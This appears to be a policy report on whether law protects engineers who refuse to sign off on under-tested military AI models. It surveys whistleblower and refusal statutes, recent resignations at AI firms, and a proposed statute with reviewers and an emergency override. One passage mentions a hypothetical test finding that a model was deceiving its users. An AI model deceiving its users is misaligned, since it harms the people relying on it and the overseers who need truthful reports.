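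The Act does not protect the engineer's refusal, so her company could argue, as in the United States, that it dismissed her for disobedience and not for her message. A similar defence succeeded in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). The bank dismissed its head of financial audit, Ms Kong, after she raised a legitimate concern about a legal document and a colleague complained about how Ms Kong had criticised her. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had dismissed Ms Kong for her conduct towards the colleague, not for raising the concern. A tribunal can order the engineer's company to keep paying her until the full hearing if she applies within seven days of her dismissal and it thinks her whistleblowing claim is likely to succeed.

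A separate part of the same Act does protect some refusals. An employer may not dismiss employees for leaving work because of a danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent and could not reasonably avert. It also may not dismiss them for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or "other persons" from such a danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef walked out after refusing to cook chicken that he considered unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" included members of the public.

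The chef's case is closer to the engineer's than anything in American workplace safety law, because he refused to release a product that might harm strangers. But the engineer would again struggle to show imminent danger, whereas the chef's customers were about to eat the chicken. She would have a better argument if soldiers planned to use the model in combat the next day. No tribunal appears to have decided whether the provision covers software used in another country.

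The pacifist would rely on the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination because of religion or "philosophical belief". The Employment Appeal Tribunal set out the requirements for such a belief in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), where a property company's head of sustainability relied on his belief in man-made climate change. The belief must be genuine, serious, coherent, worthy of respect in a democratic society and about a weighty aspect of human life. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. European human rights law has recognised pacifism as a belief since the 1970s, so the pacifist should qualify.

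His employer could still defend ordering him to work on the targeting model if the order was a proportionate way of meeting a legitimate business need. But it would struggle to justify dismissing him if it had a vacancy on a civilian project. The Act also has an exception for proportionate measures that safeguard national security, which a defence supplier might try to use.

The engineer's objection depends on missing information, so it would fail the requirement that a belief be more than an opinion. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled on a similar objection in 2007. Andrew McClintock, a magistrate in Sheffield, had asked to be excused from cases in which he might have to place a child with a same-sex couple. He argued that there was too little research on how such children fared. The tribunal held that this was not a philosophical belief, because it was an opinion "based on information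 or lack of information available".

Both employees could also bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim and argue that dismissal was too harsh a response to the refusal. Such a claim currently requires two years' service, but the period falls to six months on 1 January 2027. A tribunal would ask whether the company had acted reasonably, so the engineer's case would be stronger if she had asked for more tests and the company had refused without explanation.

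### Resignation

People without a right to refuse can still resign. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, served on a panel advising on the computers that would run the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day, but Parnas resigned in June and enclosed short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

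Parnas argued that the designers could not specify the program properly, because they did not know what weapons and decoys an enemy would use. Large programs become reliable when their users find faults and programmers correct them, but this one would have to work the first time, in a battle lasting minutes. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war. The rest of the panel was more optimistic. Its report in December 1985 recommended a looser network of weapons that could operate and be tested more independently. Parnas replied that weapons fighting the same battle would still depend on one another. The United States never built the full shield, partly because of its cost and the end of the Cold War, so the outcome does not show who was right.

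He gave up a consultancy but kept his university post, and his essays started a public debate. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may lose her whole income and any unvested shares. She also loses access to the test results, so she may know less about the next model than her former colleagues do.

Several AI staff resigned over military work in 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, stopped working in late April, just after Google announced its classified contract. She formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which said she could "no longer believe" the technology would benefit society overall. She also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel.

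Liguori had been working on routing electricity more efficiently, and nobody had asked her to work on a weapon. She objected to belonging to a company that did military work, so the right to refuse projects that her union was demanding would not have solved her problem. The same was true of René Mayrhofer, an Android security engineer who had been at Google since 2017. He told colleagues in May that, as a pacifist, he had decided long ago not to contribute to offensive military activities, and that the Pentagon agreement left him "with the only choice to resign", according to People Matters.

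Liguori's contract forbade her from ever disparaging the company. After she spoke out, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce this clause against people who criticised it after leaving, according to Breese. British law already makes such a clause void if it would prevent a whistleblowing disclosure. That would help an engineer who reports a dangerous fault to the right authority, but might not help someone who says only that her former employer's work is immoral.

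### Why conscience and safety are separate grounds

Mayrhofer and Parnas both resigned over military technology, but Mayrhofer's objection was moral, and no test result could have changed his mind. Parnas had advised the US Navy on aircraft software and had no objection to defence work in general. If someone had found a way to show that the missile shield's software would work, he would have had no reason to leave. A safety objection like his depends on evidence, but it can last as long as a moral one when the necessary tests are impossible.

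Some objections fall between the two. Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware specialist who left OpenAI in March 2026, said that AI had an important role in national security but complained that the company had announced its military agreement "without the guardrails defined" (TechRadar, *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*, 2026). Despite the headlines, she did not lead robotics engineering, according to a correction in The Decoder (2026). She might have stayed if OpenAI had taken longer and agreed firm limits, whereas the pacifist would object however strict the limits were.

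Because of this distinction, the pacifist and the engineer have to prove different things. A tribunal asks whether the pacifist is sincere, and it generally should not decide whether pacifism is correct. If he had to justify his belief on technical grounds, he would lose whenever the model passed its tests. The engineer has to show that her fear is reasonable, which her company can dispute with its own experts. If sincerity were enough, a timid evaluator could hold up a sound model indefinitely.

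The two objectors also need different remedies. The pacifist gets what he asked for if the company gives his work to a willing colleague, and the project continues. If the company gives the engineer's form to a willing colleague, she may keep her job, but the model is released with 1,700 scenarios still untested. The duty to provide cover makes conscientious objection workable in a hospital, but it would defeat the purpose of her refusal.

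If an engineer holds both objections, each can weaken the other. If she has told colleagues that all military AI is wrong, the company can argue that no number of tests would satisfy her and that her complaint about the 1,700 missing tests is a pretext. If she has approved three earlier targeting models, it can question whether she is a pacifist. She would do better to put the objections in separate messages, one asking to move to civilian work and the other listing the tests that somebody still needs to run.

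## Whether a statute protecting refusal to release unsafe defence AI would work

An engineer who refuses to sign off on a targeting model when only 300 of its 2,000 test scenarios have been run is objecting on safety grounds, so conscience laws do not protect her. Laws on danger and unlawful orders fit her case better, but each covers a different group of workers under different conditions.

| Law and people covered | What triggers protection | Belief required | Must the worker raise it first? | Who decides | Main remedy | Secret evidence |
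|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701: defence contractors' staff | Reporting wrongdoing or danger | Reasonable | The report is itself the protected act | Inspector general and Secretary, then a jury | Job back, lost pay | Intelligence agencies' work is exempt |
| Contractor bill: the same staff | Also refusing an order to break a contract-related rule | Apparently an actual violation | No | As above | As above | House text keeps the exemption |
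| Trucking law: drivers | Refusing to break a safety rule or drive a hazardous vehicle | Actual violation, or reasonable fear | Only for a hazard | OSHA, then a Labor Department judge | Job back, lost pay | No special rule |
| Section 5851: nuclear workers | Refusing an unlawful practice | Unclear | Yes, naming the illegality | OSHA, then a judge | Job back, lost pay | No special rule |
| Part 708: Energy Department contractors' staff | Refusing unlawful or dangerous work | Reasonable | Yes | The Energy Department | Job back, lost pay, but the worker cannot enforce the order | The deciding agency holds the secrets |
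| Section 44742: Boeing's unit members | A supervisor's interference | What a reasonable person would conclude | She must report the interference | The FAA | Fines, but nothing for her | No special rule |
| California Labor Code 1102.5(c): all employees | Refusing to take part in a violation | Actual violation | No | A court | Damages | No special rule |
| New Jersey's Act, after Pierce: all employees | Refusing a practice that is unlawful, fraudulent or against clear public policy | Reasonable | No | A judge, then a jury | Job back, lost pay | No special rule |
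| New York section 740: all employees | Refusing an unlawful or dangerous practice | Reasonable | No | A jury | Job back, lost pay | No special rule |
| Title VII: religious and similar objectors | A conflict between conviction and work | Sincere | She must ask for different duties | A federal agency, then a court | Different duties, or damages | No special rule |
| Section 3341(j): clearance holders | A lawful report to an approved recipient | Reasonable | The report is itself the protected act | The agency, with review by inspectors general | Clearance restored, if the agency agrees | Stays inside the government |

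All of these laws require the worker to point to something definite, such as a broken rule, a danger or a threat from a supervisor. Not knowing whether a model works is not enough. The closest existing right is a truck driver's right to refuse to set off before checking his brakes, and it exists only because a regulation requires him to be satisfied with them first. The laws also help mostly after the event. A worker may get her job and pay back, but by then her employer will usually have released the model.

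Laws that protect refusing dangerous work and laws that protect refusing illegal work differ most in how they treat honest mistakes. If the refusal is about danger, a reasonable belief that the work is dangerous is generally enough, since nobody can prove in advance that an accident would have happened. Laws about refusing illegal work more often require an actual violation, presumably because a worker can look up the rule. That assumption is more reasonable for a driver's 11-hour limit than for an AI testing rule, which may be vague, secret or only a month old.

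Part 708 and the New York law would suit the engineer best, but neither covers her because she doesn't work at a nuclear weapons laboratory or in New York.

### A testing duty to attach the right to

Nobody appears to have published a complete statute on refusing to release defence AI. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting people who refuse orders that would break a law, rule or regulation. The design assessed here draws on that recommendation and on other published proposals, which are cited where they are used. The rest is this report's own analysis, and no legislator has proposed it.

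A right to refuse unlawful releases would cover inadequately tested models only if a law required testing. According to Just Security, section 1647 of the Senate's defence bill would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, but its testing duty would fall on the Department of War, not on the supplier that employs the engineer.

Congress could list the tests itself, as it did for armoured vehicles, but the list would soon be out of date. It could instead require each supplier to agree a written test plan with the Department, and forbid delivery for operational use until the supplier has completed the plan or a Department official has signed a change to it. The 2,000 scenarios would then be legally binding, and a reviewer could enforce the rule largely by counting how many the supplier had run.

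The drawback is that a company could promise only 300 test scenarios from the start. A legal minimum would limit this. Congress could require every plan to include the kinds of tests recommended in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), in which independent testers compare a model's accuracy with that of human analysts on classified data, try to provoke errors, and repeat the work for each new version.

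### Who may refuse, and on what belief

Ganz and Koch would protect contractors, consultants, job applicants, outside evaluators and people whom an employer wrongly suspects of whistleblowing. Sayidali and colleagues add unpaid researchers, who do much of the testing and depend on access that the company can withdraw. Wide coverage makes sense for reports because an unnecessary report does little harm.

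A right to refuse needs to cover fewer people than a right to report. If an accounts clerk could refuse to invoice for a model, that would disrupt the project without revealing anything about the model's safety. The right could cover anyone the company asks to test, approve or deliver a model, or to switch on access to it. Defining the group by task would stop a company from avoiding the law by changing job titles. However, some people with useful knowledge, such as a programmer who saw a fault but has no part in the release, could only report it.

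Ganz and Koch also propose temporary permission to stay for foreign workers who would lose their visas along with their jobs. Few of these workers can hold a US security clearance, but much of a general-purpose model's testing happens before the model reaches a classified network.

It is harder to decide what a worker must believe to qualify for protection. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that experts assess AI risks so differently that a worker may struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger". It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That test works for disclosures but would be far too loose for refusals, because one more week of testing nearly always makes some accident less likely.

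A workable standard might protect a refusal if a competent evaluator could reasonably conclude that the release would break the testing duty, or that the missing tests leave a specific and serious risk unexamined. Because reasonable evaluators can disagree, the company could not overcome this protection merely by finding one who would approve the release. The company would sometimes have to accept a refusal to release a model that was in fact sound.

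### Notice and a quick decision

As under Part 708, the engineer would have to ask for a correction before refusing. She would send her manager a short notice listing the tests planned, the tests run, the risk she sees and the result that would change her mind. The manager would then have two working days to run the missing tests, explain why they are unnecessary or ask for a ruling.

An evaluator's protection would have to start when she gives notice, or the company could dismiss her before she had formally refused. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting concerns that evaluators raise as a normal part of their jobs. However, the notice period would give a manager time to find a more willing colleague. The statute would make that less useful by requiring the company to show the notice to anyone it asked to sign instead, and to attach it to the model's test record.

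An outside reviewer with a security clearance and technical training would then rule within, say, five working days. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond to it, which is too slow when delivery is a week away. The reviewer would decide only whether the refusal met the standard, not whether the model was safe.

Some proposals would create a place for such reviewers to work. *LawAI's Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group (2025)*, a set of comments from a legal research institute, suggests a designated state hotline or office for disclosures about AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes an industry-wide office with advisers to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to think a company has broken the rules. Neither proposal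 gives the office power to rule on refusals.

Staffing the reviews would be difficult. Kane and Chaudhry say that getting a clearance takes most of a year, and that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office lost people just as it was developing clearer tests. Congress would need to fund a standing group of reviewers before the right took effect. If the reviewers missed a deadline, the engineer should stay protected while a senior official decided whether the release could go ahead.

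A cleared reviewer could also reduce the problem that ended Nira Schwartz's lawsuit. The reviewer could examine the secret footage and write an unclassified finding, which the statute could let a court use when the state secrets privilege excludes the underlying evidence. A company might then have to pay damages partly because of evidence it could not discuss in open court, so it would need a full chance to answer that evidence in front of the reviewer.

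### Clearances, transfers and pay

*Egan* left Congress free to let someone outside an agency review its clearance decisions. The statute could forbid the company to punish the engineer's refusal by cutting off her access or reporting her as a security risk. The government could still suspend her clearance for a separate, documented reason, but the company would have to keep paying her while an outside reviewer checked that reason. The company would occasionally pay someone who had been careless with secrets. The government might argue that Congress was intruding on the President's control of classified information, and courts have not settled how far Congress can limit that control.

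A transfer is often the most practical outcome, and Ortho at first offered Grace Pierce one. Ganz and Koch count a punitive transfer as retaliation, so the new post would have to match the old one in pay, rank and prospects. A small firm with a single product may have no such post, and could instead put the researcher on paid leave until the reviewer ruled. Either way, the project loses the person who knows most about the gap in the tests, which is another reason to keep her notice with the model.

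A statute that protects an evaluator's pay has to cover her shares too. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to list cancelling an employee's equity as a form of retaliation. They also point to a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that penalises companies for imposing agreements that discourage reports, whether or not they enforce them. One company paid $18 million under this rule. A defence AI statute could similarly penalise companies for contracts that threaten an evaluator's shares, so that she would not have to refuse a release before finding out whether the threat was enforceable.

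### The emergency override

Sometimes the military will need a model before its tests are finished. Two existing bills offer useful precedents for such cases. According to Just Security, Adam Schiff's bill makes a designated commander accountable for each use of force or class of uses, and Elissa Slotkin's lets the Secretary waive its ban on some autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances".

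The statute could let an official of at least Under Secretary rank override a refusal to release a model. The official would sign a statement that, for example, the supplier had run 300 of 2,000 tests, its evaluator had seen a risk in smoky conditions, and the need was too urgent to wait. The permission would expire after 30 days, and the armed services committees would receive a copy. The release could then go ahead without the engineer having to sign anything.

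Officials under orders to deploy quickly might sign these statements every week. A ban on delegating the signing would help, since an Under Secretary has limited time and some reason to fear having his name on a statement after a mistaken strike, but it would not deter an official who was proud to sign.

### The engineer's case under two versions

If Congress enacted only one trigger for protection, it could be either an unlawful order or a dangerous release. The first would use the wording of the U.S. House of Representatives bill on contractors, which protects someone who refuses an order to break a law, rule or regulation. The second would protect a researcher who refused a release that she reasonably believed would create a substantial and specific danger.

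| What happens | Unlawful-order version | Danger version |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager tells her to record the other 1,700 scenarios as passed | Protected | Protected if the false record hides a serious risk |
| The form is accurate, no law requires more tests, and the team ran no smoke scenarios | Not protected | Probably protected |
| The same, but the team chose the 300 at random | Not protected | Uncertain |
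| The form is accurate, but a law forbids her to approve delivery before the plan is finished | Protected | Depends on the danger |
| The team finishes all 2,000, then she learns that soldiers will use the model in fog, which the plan left out | Not protected | Protected if her fear is reasonable |

A reviewer could decide the question of danger without choosing between experts by checking which scenarios the team tested. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 scenarios involve smoke. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them, and the chance of including none is less than one in a trillion. If the reviewer finds none among the 300 the team tested, he knows that the team did not choose them at random and that its 300 passes are no evidence about how the model performs in smoke.

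If the team did choose at random and the model passed all 30 smoke scenarios, the engineer still has a case, but a weaker one. At 95 per cent confidence, the model could fail up to about 17 of the 200 smoke scenarios, or 8.5 per cent, compared with a ceiling of about 1 per cent across the whole plan. Refusing might be reasonable if the army meant to use the model in a burning city, but not if it meant to use it to watch ships in clear weather.

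The versions also treat mistakes differently. If the Department had agreed yesterday to cut the plan to 300 scenarios and nobody had told her, the order to sign would be lawful, so she would probably lose under the House wording, however reasonable her mistake. Under the danger version, the change would be irrelevant because it did not make the model any better at seeing through smoke.

A statute with both triggers would cover more of these cases than a statute with only one. The reviewer could first count the tests, which might take an hour, and assess the danger only if the count did not settle the matter. Such a statute would lead to more disputes than the contractor bill, and some would require technical judgement.

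### Military need and elected control

Delay can also kill people, and an enemy may act before testing is finished. If a right to refuse release delayed new models months past the Pentagon's 30-day target, the government would probably repeal or suspend it the first time the country went to war.

Most of the delay would come from the tests, since the review takes a week. At 100 scenarios a week, the remaining 1,700 would take 17 weeks, but the 200 smoke scenarios would take two. If a notice names the risk, the manager can therefore deal with it quickly. Testing is also only one of many things that slow the military down. Kane and Chaudhry report that authorising software for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that the Department missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

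They also argue that skipping tests can defeat the purpose of releasing a model quickly, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified. Excessive trust is just as dangerous. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries working largely automatically shot down a British and a US aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Neither argument removes the harm that delay could cause in a true emergency, so the statute needs an override.

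One objection is that the statute would let an engineer, whom voters did not choose, obstruct a decision that belongs to elected government. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Secretary Hegseth said in January 2026 that he would reject models with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". In the same sentence he asked for models that were "factually accurate", and the missing tests would measure accuracy. With an override, an official answerable to the President makes the final decision, knowing that the model has not been adequately tested.

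Congress is also elected and needs the same information. Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, reports a presidential order that requires companies to disclose requests from Congress and withhold what the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. An order about companies should not cancel an employee's statutory right to report to a congressional committee. But employees may not be sure of that, and their employers have little reason to reassure them, so the new statute should expressly protect that right from such orders.

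### Bad motives and disagreements between experts

An evaluator who opposes a war or dislikes her manager could use missing tests as an excuse to refuse release. Motives are often mixed. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of the 30 whistleblowers they studied, and signs of moral motives in at least 87 per cent. Ganz and Koch would protect reports whatever the motive, which is sensible because a resentful employee can still be right about the danger.

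The notice is the better safeguard for refusals. An evaluator who has to name the missing tests and say what result would satisfy her cannot easily invent a new objection after the model passes. A fixed test plan helps for the same reason. An evaluator determined to obstruct release could still cite a real gap each time, since no plan covers everything, and a reviewer might need to see several of her refusals before noticing the pattern.

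Disagreement among experts is a more serious problem, and New Jersey's judges cited it when they ruled against Pierce. Methods for testing general-purpose models are immature, so a reviewer could easily be wrong about whether 300 scenarios are enough. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, concede that the standards for it "barely exist".

The statute can narrow many disputes by having the reviewer check whether the team ran the tests that everyone had agreed on. If that does not settle the dispute, the reviewer considers whether a competent evaluator could hold the engineer's view. If the reviewer wrongly sides with the engineer, the company has to arrange a transfer or some paid leave, but the engineer still cannot stop the project.

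### Replacing the engineer or the supplier

Given that concession, critics could make the opposite complaint, that the right would achieve nothing because a colleague will sign instead. Willing colleagues probably exist. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites a Georgetown University study which found ethical concerns largely did not deter AI professionals from working with the Pentagon. The most common reasons people at commercial firms gave for staying away were discomfort about how the military would use the technology and worry about causing harm. The study predates the disputes of 2026, when some of those people may have changed their minds.

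The replacement could also be an AI system. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), which considers whether AI agents could report wrongdoing, describes current machines as designed not to be "aware" that their work might be illegal or unethical. This is too sweeping, since commercial models already decline some requests. But a company that uses a model as its tester also writes the model's instructions, and no employment law protects a model that flags a problem. The paper's description suggests why a manager in a hurry might want to replace human evaluators with AI, though the paper does not propose this.

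The statute could address both problems by requiring a named person to sign every release after reading any earlier refusal. An AI system could run the scenarios and draft the report, but a person would have to accept responsibility for it. Her colleague might still sign, but he would know about the smoke, and the army would receive the warning with the model. For the engineer's purposes, that is much better than the present situation, where her message may go no further than her manager.

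Companies that respect the right to refuse might lose work to companies that don't. The Department has plenty of suppliers to choose from, having signed agreements with eight for its classified networks in May 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Kane and Chaudhry add that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered officials to end contracts with companies that limit how the military uses their technology, which rewards suppliers that impose fewer conditions.

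A federal statute would be better than a company policy because it would bind every supplier and subcontractor at once. Companies would then be tempted to compete by offering the shortest test plan. The legal minimum for testing would have to prevent this and also cover models that the Department builds for itself.

### Independent testers

Congress could rely less on suppliers' evaluators instead of protecting them. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* says that industry leaders have a growing role in testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund permanent testing centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, with part of the work outside the Pentagon.

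A tester whose salary does not depend on the sale needs less courage to report a failure. Independent centres could also develop the methods that everyone now lacks, so they would probably improve safety more than a right to refuse, if they existed and had enough staff. But Kane and Chaudhry found in August 2026 that the Department had missed deadlines to set up a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an AI oversight group, all of which Congress had authorised in the previous year's defence law. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had meanwhile dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

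Outside testers can also be less independent than they appear. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory host the work. Two of its staff belonged to the group that reviewed TRW's missile software in the 1990s using data that the companies had already processed. Outside testers need the raw results, and often an employee like the engineer knows which results are missing.

### Rewards and a whistleblower office

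Beri and Baker studied what makes people report wrongdoing to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They filled in 58 fields per case from interviews, news reports and academic work, usually spending 90 minutes to three hours on each.

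Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, and whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43 to 57 per cent. The ranges reflect cases where the sources were inconclusive. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to an outsider. Money was a factor for 27 per cent, although few had any prospect of an official reward.

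Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and contains only people whose reports got through. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could be between about 40 and 80 per cent. They also did not set out to study people who refuse a task.

One of its cases, however, closely resembles the engineer's. David Lochridge, director of marine operations at the submersible company OceanGate, objected in January 2018 to carrying people in the Titan without a proper scan of its hull. The company fired him and later sued him. He dropped his retaliation complaint before OSHA reached a finding. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. A five-day ruling could have put his objection on an official record while he could still press it, though it might not have saved them.

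Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. An AI whistleblower office should pay people a share of any penalty that results from their report, as the SEC does when it pays 10 to 30 per cent, and the penalties should be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. The government should ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. People should be able to report anonymously through secure systems that protect their identity. The office needs enough staff and money to sort the reports. It also needs publicity and training so that people know about it, endorsements to help them trust it, and advisers for those unsure whether to come forward.

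Sorting reports is a large job. The SEC received about 24,980 reports in the 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite a complaint that only 30 to 50 employees handle the reports.

Rewards would do little for the engineer. If no law requires the missing tests, her company pays no penalty, so there is no money for her to share. Beri and Baker also suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need the full reward, and evaluators may be in the same position. Paying people to refuse would be worse, because she would earn more by finding fault with a sound model. Anonymity wouldn't help either, since her manager knows whose signature is missing. The advisers could help her most, if she could reach one with security clearance within a day or two.

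### Contract terms

The Department could require much of this in its contracts without waiting for Congress. A clause could oblige the supplier to finish an agreed test plan, hand over the complete record and pass on any evaluator's objection. But the Department could drop the clause just as easily, and a programme manager in a hurry would have a reason to do so. The June memorandum makes suppliers cautious about proposing conditions themselves, although a promise to finish tests before delivery does not limit how the military may use the model afterwards.

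In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make some reporting compulsory. According to Vincent, companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Department about serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding them to be material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had supplied was still accurate and complete.

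The bill is about security and does not mention refusal, but that certificate could help an evaluator. If her tests showed that the model was deceiving its users and her manager told her to leave this out, she could refuse to help prepare a false statement to the government. The contractor bill would probably protect that refusal. It would not protect her if she refused because the smoke scenarios were never tested, since the company would have no results to report.

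An AI company could also give its evaluators an enforceable right, in their employment contracts, to withhold their signatures without losing pay or shares until the agreed tests are done. Experienced evaluators with security clearances are scarce, so they could ask for this right before accepting a job.
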